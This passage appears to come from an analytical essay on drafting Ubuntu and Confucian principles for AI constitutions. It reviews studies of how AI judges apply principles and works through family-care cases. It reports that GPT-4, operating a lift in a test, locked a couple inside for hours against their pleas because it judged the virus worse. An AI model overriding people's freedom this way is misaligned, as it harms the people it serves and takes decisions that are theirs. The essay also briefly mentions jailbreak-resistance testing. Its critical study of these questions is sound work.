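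They then took 1,800 short conversations from existing data in which people had already chosen the better of two replies. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, chose between the two replies in each conversation once per principle, which produced 333,000 choices to compare with people's.

The judge's choice matched the human choice 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The three principles that matched best, each a little over 62% of the time, were about helping the user take care of people they are close to, meeting the needs of the user's loved ones, and helping people dear to the user. These are among the closest of the 185 principles to the Confucian idea that care begins with the family. The principle that matched worst, at 51.1%, was Anthropic's instruction to choose the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user".

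Principles that described what a response should do matched better than those that described what it should avoid, with odds of a match 1.27 times as high. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as a 27% higher likelihood, but the 27% increase is in the odds, not the probability. If a negative principle matches 55% of the time, a positive one would match about 61% of the time. Principles about behaviour, such as avoiding giving advice, did better than principles about traits, such as being reliable, by only about one percentage point.

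Kyrychenko and colleagues don't test why. One likely reason is that a negative principle often doesn't help a judge choose between two ordinary replies. If neither reply is threatening, "choose the least threatening response" gives the judge no reason to prefer either, while "choose the most reliable response" usually gives it some reason. Behaviour may also be easier to judge than traits because a judge can see behaviour in the reply but has to infer a trait.

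Another possible reason is that the positive and negative principles were about different things. Two of the researchers labelled existing principles as positive or negative, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Many negative principles require caution, such as not giving medical advice, and someone who asks a medical question probably prefers an answer. A better test would compare positive and negative wordings of the same principle. A drafter could easily do this with "choose the response that does more to share care fairly" and "choose the response that does less to put care on one person".

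These results don't show how consistently people apply principles, because in most cases the people in the data picked the reply they liked better without seeing any of the 185 principles. The researchers also report the matches by type of conversation, not by the culture of the people who chose, so the best-matching principles could differ in Durban or Seoul. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, a 2025 paper by Maarten Buyl and colleagues that He and colleagues cite, argues that human annotators can use their discretion arbitrarily and that models may not reproduce that discretion. If so, developers also need to check human verdicts under a principle before treating them as the correct answers.

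The American statements give some evidence about how far people agree on values. The 20 that drew the most disagreement included one putting the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare. "The community comes before the individual" would be a poor summary of Ubuntu, and it would also be a principle that many Americans reject.

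### What trained models learned

Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained two models from a version of Llama-3-8B, one using 58 principles drawn at random from Anthropic's constitution and the other using 15 of those 58. Both learned from 11,230 conversations in a dataset about harmful requests. The researchers then gave 300 new prompts to each trained model and the original model, and another copy of Llama-3-8B chose the better reply under each principle in turn.

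The trained models did best on cautious principles, most of them negative. The judge preferred the reply of the model trained on 58 principles in 62.7% of cases under the principle of being least threatening or aggressive, and in 62.0% under the one about avoiding medical advice. That model won between 55% and 58% of the time under Anthropic's four principles about not offending non-Western people, but only 28.7% under the principle about equality and 25.7% under the one about answering in a friendly way. Over all the principles, it won 45.5% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained model.

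There were exceptions. The models did fairly well on the positive principle of being harmless, helpful and honest, and worst on a principle the researchers had labelled negative, which was about showing ethical awareness without sounding condescending.

Kyrychenko and colleagues conjecture that models follow clear, specific rules rigidly and can't adapt abstract ones to the context as people can. The training data suggest a simpler explanation. The models were trained on harmful requests, where a cautious response is usually better, so they became more cautious and less friendly in general. That would account for their poor results on friendliness without assuming any limit on what models can understand.

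The two results also measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The first shows that a judge using positive principles agrees more often with people. The second shows how a model's replies changed after training on a mixture of principles, most of which were unlike the ones that did well in the first test. The second result means that choosing a principle people like is not enough. If a developer adds "help the user care for their family" to a constitution and then trains only on requests for weapons and insults, the model gets almost no practice in applying it.

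Much of the list of 58 principles was apparently unnecessary. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, a model trained on 15 principles scored 0.679, one trained on all 58 scored 0.580, and the untrained model scored 0.447. The model trained on 15 also did about as well as the one trained on 58 on a test of misuse, and was slightly better at not refusing harmless requests.

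The researchers chose the 15 principles by finding which ones led the judge to the same choices and dropping the redundant ones. The same method could test the objection that Ubuntu is redundant. A developer could run the judge over a few thousand conversations twice, once with an Ubuntu principle and once with "choose the most respectful response". If the judge picked the same reply nearly every time, adding the Ubuntu principle would make almost no difference to that judge's feedback. This wouldn't establish that Ubuntu is redundant as an ethic, since the judge might not understand it.

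### Does the model fill the gap?

Critics of vague principles can use both experiments to argue that a principle often doesn't decide the verdict. When a principle doesn't settle a case, the judge still has to answer, so it relies on what it learned in training, often called its *prior*. In such cases, a developer who writes "show more ubuntu" gets the model's existing idea of a good answer, labeled as Ubuntu.

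He et al. provide evidence for this by testing the judges' default readings. They used only conversations where a broad and a narrow reading of a rule gave opposite verdicts, and checked which reading each judge followed without instructions on how to interpret the rule. All five judges favoured the broad reading on average, but to different degrees and not for every rule. Most read the rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly, for example. They conclude that developers who use the same constitution but start from different models may end up with quite different assistants.

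The clearest example is the rule about equality, which divided the five models more than any other rule. But when the researchers gave one of the models all 12 instructions on interpretation, its verdicts on this rule hardly changed. The highest entropy was 0.029, lower than for any other rule. That model applied the rule very consistently, but other models applied it differently.

Kyrychenko and colleagues found that, on conversations chosen to test helpfulness, an AI judge told to respect the customs of traditional culture or religion matched people's choices 65.6% of the time. With the principle "Choose the response that is more helpful", it matched them 66.8% of the time. Many of these conversations came from Reddit forums, including ones about physics and baking, where traditional customs rarely matter. The judge was probably picking the reply that seemed better overall, whichever principle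 it was given.

A check that Kyrychenko and colleagues ran on their judge supports this interpretation. They wrote 50 questions, each with one reply that followed a particular principle and one that didn't. The judge picked the intended reply 90% of the time when given the right principle, and 77.1% of the time when given a principle written for a different question. The researchers say the second figure is so high mostly because the principles also fitted the other questions. That may be true of some, but a judge that favored the intended replies regardless of the principle would have produced the same result.

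In a 2024 exchange with He and colleagues, GPT-4 had to fill the gaps in a vague set of principles, Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The researchers told GPT-4 to operate a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside. Told that eight hours had passed and the couple had been shouting for help, it still did nothing. It had considered that keeping them there might count as imprisonment, but had decided that the virus was worse.

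The first law had no rule for weighing a person's freedom against their safety, so the model weighed them itself. A principle about caring for others has the same gap, and relational ethics makes it more likely that someone will need to fill it. Metz would object that locking people in is extremely unfriendly, but a judge given only the words "care for the user" wouldn't have that objection to work from.

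Written principles may still be useful despite this argument. The judge did better with the right principle than with the wrong one, and rewriting a rule changed verdicts a great deal. The judges in both experiments were also far weaker than the best models of 2026, which may well apply principles more consistently. But when a principle allows several readings, a stronger model still has to choose one, and it may consistently choose one the drafter didn't intend.

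A developer can check how much a principle affects an AI judge's verdicts by running the judge with the principle, with an unrelated principle and with none. If the verdicts hardly change, the principle isn't guiding the judge. This check matters especially for Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, because the judge's prior understanding of these traditions may include the ranking of women below men that the drafter is trying to remove.

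### Rules, judgment and worked cases

Developers have long disagreed about how specific principles should be. In a 2023 experiment, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic compared general principles with specific ones. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues' summary, a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control over particular behaviour. This helps explain why Anthropic's 2023 list contained both kinds. It also suggests that a broad Ubuntu principle could make an assistant kinder in general, but that drafters would need a separate sentence to reliably teach it to share care equally between spouses.

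Anthropic's 2026 constitution moves further from specific rules, generally preferring good values and judgment because rules can't anticipate every situation. One of its examples is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone talks about their emotions. If Claude had to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than meeting people's needs. The constitution keeps firm rules for high-stakes matters and for cases where people would otherwise try to argue Claude out of its commitments.

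Mencius treats the rule about touching hands similarly. His refusal to bend his principles to save the kingdom also resembles Anthropic's reason for keeping some rules firm, which is that someone who accepts every argument for an exception is easy to manipulate.

If judges fill gaps from their priors, relying on their judgment means relying on those priors. That may be reasonable for honesty, since a model has read a great deal about it from many points of view. It is riskier for *hunhu*, which is far less common in the training data and is sometimes used there as a reason for telling women to keep quiet. Anthropic's approach therefore works best for traditions the model already understands well. For Ubuntu, a drafter has to supply more of the content, in rules or some other form.

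Worked cases can also clarify vague principles. Caputo argues that developers should learn from the way rules and cases work together in law. He describes a judge who starts from a statute and then looks at how earlier courts applied it. Each earlier case shows how the rule applies to particular facts, and many varied cases make its meaning clearer. Precedents also limit the judge, because she can't depart too far from them.

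Cases suit both traditions better than a list of maxims. Much of the *Analects* and the *Mencius* consists of cases, and South African courts have decided cases that apply Ubuntu. The story of Zi Lu and Ran You, for example, would give an AI judge much more guidance than "adapt your advice to the user".

Cases can also mislead. The rule requiring a song came from a process that showed a model three difficult conversations, and He and colleagues note that this method sometimes produced rules narrowly tailored to its examples. If a drafter illustrated a principle about exceptions with only the drowning sister-in-law, the assistant could learn to make exceptions for drowning and little else. Several varied cases would help, including some where the rule holds. Caputo also accepts that precedents can fail to settle a case, and that judges then fall back on their values. An AI judge would again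 fall back on its prior.

Someone also has to choose the cases. If a drafter included the judgment in *Makwanyane* but left out the neighbours who call a childless woman less than a person, the judge would learn a revised Ubuntu. That version is good to teach, but the judge would have no sign that it was revised unless the drafter said so.

### What a pair of answers can't show

A more radical objection is that comparisons between pairs of answers can't capture relational duties, however good the principle or the cases. A duty to a parent or a friend belongs to a particular relationship and lasts for years, while a preference pair contains two replies at one moment and a label for the better one.

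A preference label ranks two answers without showing whether either is acceptable. Suppose a woman's in-laws expect her to leave her job and nurse her husband's mother. If one draft tells her to do so cheerfully and the other tells her to rest first, a judge will prefer the second. The assistant then learns that resting first is better, although neither draft mentions that her husband owes his mother care too. This weakness isn't decisive. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites a single answer, so it could add the husband's duty without needing a better draft for comparison. A developer could also collect more varied drafts.

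Another problem is that a pair shows very little of the relationship. Kyrychenko and colleagues used conversations with only one question and one reply, and they cut replies off at 250 words. A judge can't tell from this whether a daughter has neglected her mother for years or only missed a phone call. But an assistant giving advice often doesn't know either, and a good reply would ask. Longer conversations would solve much of this problem, because the user could describe the relationship and the judge could assess how well the advice fits it.

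The objection is more serious when the relationship is between the user and the assistant itself. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) examine how to govern these relationships. They argue that interactions can create moral obligations whether or not the AI system is conscious, and that these obligations grow as the relationship deepens. They divide systems into four levels: simple tools, systems that adapt to the user, systems that form emotional bonds, and chatbots designed as companions.

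Their main evidence comes from Replika, a companion chatbot that remembers past conversations, keeps a consistent personality and rewards frequent use. About half of its users had made it their romantic partner. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, the company removed its romantic features without warning. Users described grief like that people feel when a human relationship ends. The share of posts about mental health in the Replika forum on Reddit rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

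Nobody could have predicted the harm from Replika by comparing two of its replies. Each reply may have been warm and harmless, and the harm came from months of attachment followed by a sudden change. Pasandi and Pasandi want developers to assess what kind of relationships a system's features will produce before releasing it. They also cite Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who argue that real participation puts affected communities at the centre instead of extracting their preferences as targets for a system to optimise. Amugongo and colleagues ask developers for something similar.

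Pasandi and Pasandi describe a study in which some Replika users felt the chatbot had needs and emotions that they had to look after. An assistant trained on relational principles could make this problem worse, because both Ubuntu and Confucian ethics teach people to respond to care with care. If a judge rewards replies that invite users to care for the assistant, users may feel that they owe it the attention they owe their families.

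Ordinary preference data gives developers little help in preventing an assistant from building a relationship with the user, since the instruction to avoid this matched people's choices only about as often as chance would. People may not mind a warm reply, or most of the replies they saw may have been equally warm. A drafter who uses either tradition should therefore state in the constitution that the duties it describes are between people, and a developer should test the assistant in conversations that continue for weeks.

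## Draft principles from both traditions, tested on three cases

Philosophers have already turned parts of both traditions into guidance for machines. Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, derives seven rules from the *Analects* for future robots that could make moral decisions. In shortened form, a robot must:

1. fulfil its assigned role before anything else
2. not do to people what they would most dislike, if it has another option
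3. speak and act in a trustworthy way
4. assess each situation flexibly and make the most appropriate decision
5. be humble in manner and speech
6. respect its task and the person it is talking to
7. help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this would break rule 1 or 2, and refuse to help with immoral projects

Rule 1 comes from *zhong*, which translators usually render as loyalty. Liu takes it to mean faithfulness to the duties of one's role, not devotion to a superior, so a nursing robot shouldn't start judging whether a patient's life is worth saving. Rule 2 comes from Confucius's advice not to impose on others what one doesn't want oneself. Robots don't want anything, so Liu would give them a ranking of human preferences. If people dislike radical injustice more than injury, Liu thinks a robot with a suitable role could conceivably take part in an uprising. A developer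 who adopted rule 2 as a simple ban on harming people might not expect that.

Liu tests the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. A robot that drives the trolley or works for the railway should divert it, because its job includes limiting harm, but a robot that is only passing by should do nothing. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge, and no robot should do that, whatever its job.

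These answers are definite, but only because Liu has already decided what each job requires. She also thinks a self-driving car shouldn't sacrifice its driver to save a school bus full of children. This fits her view of the trolley if vehicles must protect the people inside first and limit harm to everyone else second. But the word "role" doesn't settle that priority, so someone has to write it down.

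Liu leaves filial duty out of the rules. She argues that it belongs to natural families, and that a robot with a special devotion to its designer or adoptive parents could be very dangerous. This is sensible for a robot's own conduct, but an assistant also advises people about their families. Suppose a woman asks how to do right by her mother-in-law. Under rule 7, the assistant should help her become a better person, but the rules don't specify what a good daughter-in-law does.

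The ranking of the virtues isn't complete either. In her blog post *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, Liu asks readers which virtue robots should put first when, for example, loyalty conflicts with humaneness, or obedience with righteousness. The situations include assisted suicide and whom a rescue robot should save first. A survey is a reasonable way to find out what people would accept, but the resulting ranking would reflect popular opinion and might not be Confucian.

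In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz treats machines as tools of the people who design them, and argues on African grounds that designers shouldn't program them to maximise total well-being. In his view, a self-driving car with two critically injured passengers shouldn't run over a pedestrian to reach the hospital in time, because the pedestrian has dignity. An automated weapon may help a small people resist enslavement even if a larger population profits from their labour, because groups have rights too.

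Metz's other two arguments bear more on everyday advice. He thinks "family first" is a sound principle, so a household robot should welcome visitors but, by default, save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the mother is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy. Priority traditionally depended on blood, but Metz says it is now more common to think that it depends on how long or how closely people have shared their lives. He also defends self-sacrifice. A mother may give her son food even when she would benefit more from eating it herself, and a parent may set a care robot to save a sick child first in a fire. Metz claims only that such sacrifices are permissible. If a drafter changed "may" to "should", the assistant would ask people for sacrifices, probably most often the people who already make them.

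Amugongo and colleagues apply their four Ubuntu principles to whole development projects. In one example, a tool that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics, clinicians, pharmacists and patient representatives meet to agree on what would count as success, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. Patients get detailed control over the reuse of their data instead of consenting only once. A judge comparing two answers can't use these steps, but a developer could use the same method to write training principles. A workshop that included women who had nursed their in-laws would probably catch problems that a drafter working alone would miss.

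### Six illustrative principles

A drafter could write a principle at three levels of detail: a maxim taken directly from the tradition, a reconstructed principle that borrows from modern philosophers, and a behavioural rule that a judge can check by reading the answer. The six principles below are illustrations. Nobody has measured how judges apply them, so the claims below about judges are predictions.

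| | Ubuntu | Confucian |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim | Choose the response that better reflects the idea that a person is a person through other persons. | Choose the more harmonious response. |
| Reconstruction | Choose the response that better helps the people involved share their lives and care for one another, without anyone dominating anyone else. | Choose the response that better helps family members fulfil their roles, without asking any of them to do what the others would refuse to do in the same position. |
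| Rule | If a relative needs help that the user can give, choose the response that more clearly advises giving it. | If the user asks about a parent, choose the response that more clearly advises continued care and gentle disagreement. |

The Ubuntu reconstruction follows Metz, and the Confucian one combines Herr's appeal to reciprocity with Pang-White's revised roles. Neither mentions sex. A well-meaning drafter might write rules like these after deciding that the maxims were too vague.

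### A job or a mother-in-law

A woman asks whether she should leave her job to nurse her husband's mother, as his family expects. Suppose the assistant drafts three answers. The *accept* answer praises her devotion and helps her plan her resignation. The *share* answer suggests that she, her husband and his relatives list the care his mother needs and divide it among themselves, and asks what she wants for her own work. The *decline* answer tells her that his mother is his responsibility and that she should keep her job.

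| Principle | Favoured answer | Where judges would split | Who gets the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu maxim | Accept or share | Whether other people's duty to her matters as much as hers to them | The wife, if accept wins |
| Confucian maxim | Accept or share | Whether harmony means avoiding a quarrel | The wife, if it does |
| Ubuntu reconstruction | Share | Whether the family's pressure amounts to domination | Anyone able to help |
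| Confucian reconstruction | Share | Whether to believe a husband who says he would resign in her place | Both spouses |
| Ubuntu rule | Accept | Whether she "can" help if it costs her the job | Whoever the family asks, usually a woman |
| Confucian rule | Unclear | Whether "parent" includes a husband's mother | The wife, if it does |

The Confucian rule is the easiest to repair with a definition. A judge who reads it literally would not apply it, since the woman hasn't asked about her own parent. A judge familiar with the older texts might apply it anyway, because wives in those texts had a duty to care for their parents-in-law as their own parents. The drafter could settle this by adding "parents include parents-in-law", and most judges would then choose the accept answer.

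That definition treats men and women alike, since it would also apply to a man asking about his wife's mother. But few families ask a son-in-law to resign, so the assistant would mostly give this advice to women.

A better definition is "spouses owe the same care to both sets of parents". Under it, the accept answer looks incomplete because it leaves out what the husband owes his mother, so the share answer wins. Judges would probably agree about as often under either definition, but this one makes them consider someone who isn't in the conversation.

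The same repair works less well on the Ubuntu rule. Adding "everyone who can help should help" would favour the share answer, but judges would still have to decide what "can" means. If the mother needs care all day, someone has to give up some income. The rule doesn't specify whether that should be the lowest earner, often the wife, or whether the others should make up her lost wages. A drafter who wants to keep the old arrangement from returning because the wife earns least has to add a sentence about money.

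### A bonus and a cousin's school fees

A man who has received a bonus asks whether he must use it to pay a cousin's school fees. In the *pay* answer, the assistant tells him to cover them in full. In the *contribute* answer, it suggests that he find out what the cousin needs and what other relatives can give, then pay a share that leaves his own household secure. In the *keep* answer, it tells him that the money is his and he needn't feel guilty.

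| Principle | Favoured answer | Where judges would split | Who gets the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu maxim | Pay or contribute | How much is enough | The man, more so if judges expect men to provide |
| Confucian maxim | Pay or contribute | Whether a polite refusal is harmonious | The man, on the same condition |
| Ubuntu reconstruction | Contribute | Whether pressing him for money is domination | Nobody by sex or age |
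| Confucian reconstruction | Contribute | What the others would do with a bonus of their own | Nobody by sex or age |
| Ubuntu rule | Pay | Whether the cousin "needs" this school | Whoever earns most, often an older man |
| Confucian rule | None | It shouldn't matter, since no parent is involved | Nobody |

The man asked whether he *must* pay, but the principles don't distinguish between answers that call paying a duty and answers that call it generous. Metz expects Africans and Westerners to differ on this. In Ukpokolo, he reports that Westerners tend to regard giving people what they have no right to as generosity, while more Africans consider it a duty, in proportion to what the giver can afford and the recipient needs. A drafter who wants a principle to reflect Ubuntu should therefore state that helping can be an obligation. Otherwise, a judge trained mostly on English text may treat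 the "generous" answer as more reasonable.

The saying about the two cows, from the anti-apartheid leader Walter Sisulu, is already a worked case. The milk of one cow is enough for the owner, and the people who receive the rest are worse off than he is. The owner gives away milk and not a cow, so a strict reader could conclude that the man should give from his surplus income and leave his savings alone. Sisulu may not have meant the saying so exactly, but it guides a judge better than the maxim about persons does.

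A drafter could attach two modern cases to the Ubuntu rule. In one, a man with money to spare has a cousin who will have to leave school unless someone pays, and the better answer tells the man he ought to help. In the other, the cousin has a place at a good free school but would prefer an expensive one, and the better answer leaves the choice to the man. With both cases to compare, judges would have to ask what happens to the cousin if the man refuses. They would probably agree much more often, though not when both claims are strong, as when the man was saving the bonus for his own daughter's fees.

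Metz's remarks on putting family first suggest adding a case about closeness. Under the older view, the man owes all his cousins the same, while under the newer one he owes more to a cousin he grew up with than to one he met once at a wedding. The Confucian tradition fairly clearly puts his own parents and children first, but none of the three Confucian principles in the table includes this order, so a drafter who wanted it would have to add it.

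The answer that tells the man to keep his money treats the request purely as a burden. Metz describes an elderly woman at a public meeting on ubuntu who said that, for her, the problem with being poor was that she couldn't help others. An assistant could reasonably ask the man whether he would like to be the one who got his cousin through school, and still tell him he shouldn't go into debt for it.

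The developer can also use this case to check for hidden ranking. They can give a judge the same conversation with a woman receiving the bonus, and then with a girl as the cousin. If the judge tells men to pay and women to keep their money, or supports paying only for boys, the judge isn't applying the principle neutrally, whatever its wording.

### A controlling father

An adult user wants to cut off a controlling father. The *stay* answer advises patience, regular visits and raising the problem with him privately. The *limit* answer helps the user tell the father what has to change and see him less until it does. The *leave* answer helps the user write a last message and end contact.

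| Principle | Favoured answer | Where judges would split | Who gets the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu maxim | Stay or limit | Whether a controlling relationship helps anyone become a fuller person | The child, if judges defer to elders |
| Confucian maxim | Stay or limit | Whether keeping quiet is harmony | The child, if it is |
| Ubuntu reconstruction | Limit, or leave if nothing less works | How serious the control has to be | Neither, by age |
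| Confucian reconstruction | Limit | Whether a child may ever give up the role | Both, though more often the child |
| Ubuntu rule | None, unless the father needs help | Whether loneliness is a need | The child, if it is |
| Confucian rule | Stay | Hardly anywhere | The child, by generation |

"Controlling" can describe a father who phones every evening with advice about car insurance, or one who takes his daughter's wages and threatens her friends. Judges applying the Confucian rule would choose the answer that advises staying in both cases. They would agree with each other, but their advice would be dangerous for the second father's daughter. The rule also does more harm the more a father controls his child, because continuing to care for him then means continuing to obey him. Where families control daughters more closely than sons, that harm falls mainly on women.

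The rule needs a carefully worded exception. "Unless the parent has used or threatened violence" is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover the father who takes his daughter's wages without threatening her. "Unless the relationship is unhealthy" covers him, but some judges would also apply it to the father with views on car insurance, and judges would disagree about most cases in between. A drafter could try "unless the parent prevents the user from deciding where to live, where to work or whom to see". That covers the wages if the daughter needs them to move out, and judges would probably disagree only about how much pressure counts as prevention.

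An exception should also specify what to do when it applies. A judge who knows only that the duty of care has lapsed may choose whichever answer sounds most supportive, which could easily be the leave answer. A drafter can use Metz's condition that substantially unfriendly treatment is acceptable only when someone needs it to prevent or correct comparable unfriendliness. Metz explains that respecting people's capacity for friendship means responding to how they have used it, but that this doesn't justify making wrongdoers suffer merely because they deserve it. By that standard, the daughter may end contact if seeing her father less wouldn't stop him from controlling her. She has less reason to end it just to punish him, or to refuse ever to speak to him again if he changes.

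Metz wrote the condition for kidnapping and police shootings, which are much more serious than a family quarrel. Applying it also requires facts that an assistant often doesn't have, such as whether she has already tried to set limits. But the judge can use it to check whether the assistant asks what she has tried.

The Confucian texts are harder to adapt because they allow a minister to resign but expect a child who disagrees to go on serving. Pang-White's view that children of abusive parents may judge how much they owe supports the limit answer, and perhaps the leave answer in the worst cases. A drafter who adopts this view should include a case where the child leaves, because a judge who knows the older texts may otherwise assume that a child can never leave.

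### Can a principle be both vague and hierarchical?

In the introduction to his 2011 article, Metz considers the objections that Ubuntu is too vague, too collectivist and out of date. He says it would be incoherent to hold all three, because the more someone claims that Ubuntu "admits of any interpretation", the less they can claim that it is "inherently collectivist".

The argument seems to apply equally to hierarchy. If Ubuntu's maxim allows any interpretation, it allows an egalitarian one, so critics can't also say it inherently ranks men above women or old people above young ones.

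This is right about a principle that could mean anything, but hardly any principle is that empty. A will that leaves "most of the money to my sons and something to my daughters" is vague about the amounts but clear about who gets more. A moral idea can likewise be both vague and collectivist. Metz quotes a writer on public policy who thought that ubuntu entails "the supreme value of society" and puts communal duties above individual rights. That view leaves open what society's interests are, but not whose interests take priority. Metz also words his claim as a matter of degree ("the more" and "the less"), so at most he shows that each objection weakens the other.

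Critics can more easily raise both the vagueness and hierarchy objections to Confucian ethics without contradicting themselves, because the objections can apply to different parts of the tradition. *Ren* and harmony are vague, while the instruction that a wife should follow her husband is precise and ranks people.

The more important reply is that an instruction can lead to sexist outcomes without being inherently sexist. An employer might tell managers to promote people who "fit in". If nearly all the managers are men who play golf together, they may promote other golfers year after year, and agree with each other while doing it. The instruction mentions neither sex, but it is so vague that the managers' existing preferences decide the outcome, and their decisions are hard to challenge.

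Maxims in a constitution can work in the same way. If a judge's most definite ideas about a harmonious marriage are the old ranked duties, the vague maxim produces verdicts that follow that ranking. These verdicts may be consistent, as one model's were on the equality rule in He and colleagues' experiment, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the maxim was clear.

Judges' verdicts on a single maxim could also reveal both vagueness and hierarchy. Suppose half of a panel prefer the accept answer when a wife asks about her husband's mother, but none prefer it when a husband asks about his wife's mother. The maxim is too vague to settle the wife's case, since the panel is evenly divided. It also puts a duty on wives that it doesn't put on husbands, since the judges who lean towards sacrifice do so only when a woman would make it.

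A defender of Ubuntu can answer that this would be the judges' fault, not the maxim's. That is a fair judgement of the tradition, and it supports extending Metz's argument from collectivism to hierarchy. But a developer is choosing a sentence for particular judges, and if they read ranked duties into it, the assistant learns those duties, whoever is at fault. Metz himself proposes replacing the maxim with a more precise principle, and the Ubuntu reconstruction favours the share answer for the woman mainly because it explicitly rules out domination.

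### Precision and equality

In the cases above, a drafter doesn't have to give up precision to make a principle fair. "Spouses owe the same care to both sets of parents" is about as precise as "a wife should care for her husband's parents", and it treats the spouses equally. The vague maxims also weren't reliably fair.

A drafter has to choose between vagueness and hierarchy only if they get precision by copying inherited rules. New rules avoid this choice, but they are less faithful to the older Confucian texts or to Ubuntu proverbs and customs.

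The equal rule for spouses also leaves open how many hours each should give and what to do if both mothers fall ill in the same month. A drafter could require exactly half from each, which judges could easily check, but that would be bad advice for a couple in which one works nights and the other is already at home with a baby. Rosenlee's objection to keeping score in a marriage applies here. The principle should probably be precise about who owes care and leave the amounts to the couple.

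The Ubuntu rule about helping relatives never mentions sex, but it still burdens the people whom families ask most. To correct this, the rule has to direct attention to relatives nobody has asked, for example by favoring answers in which the assistant tries to find out who else could help. A judge can check that by reading the answer, so the correction makes the rule only slightly less precise.

Age is harder to deal with than sex. Few people want to drop the duty to look after an old father who can't cook or wash. A drafter can keep most of it by replacing "parents" with "parents who can't manage alone", which gives the controlling father a claim when he is ill but no right to run his daughter's life when he is well. But a healthy old man would no longer be owed anything special for being old, which both Ubuntu elders and Confucian scholars would consider a serious loss.
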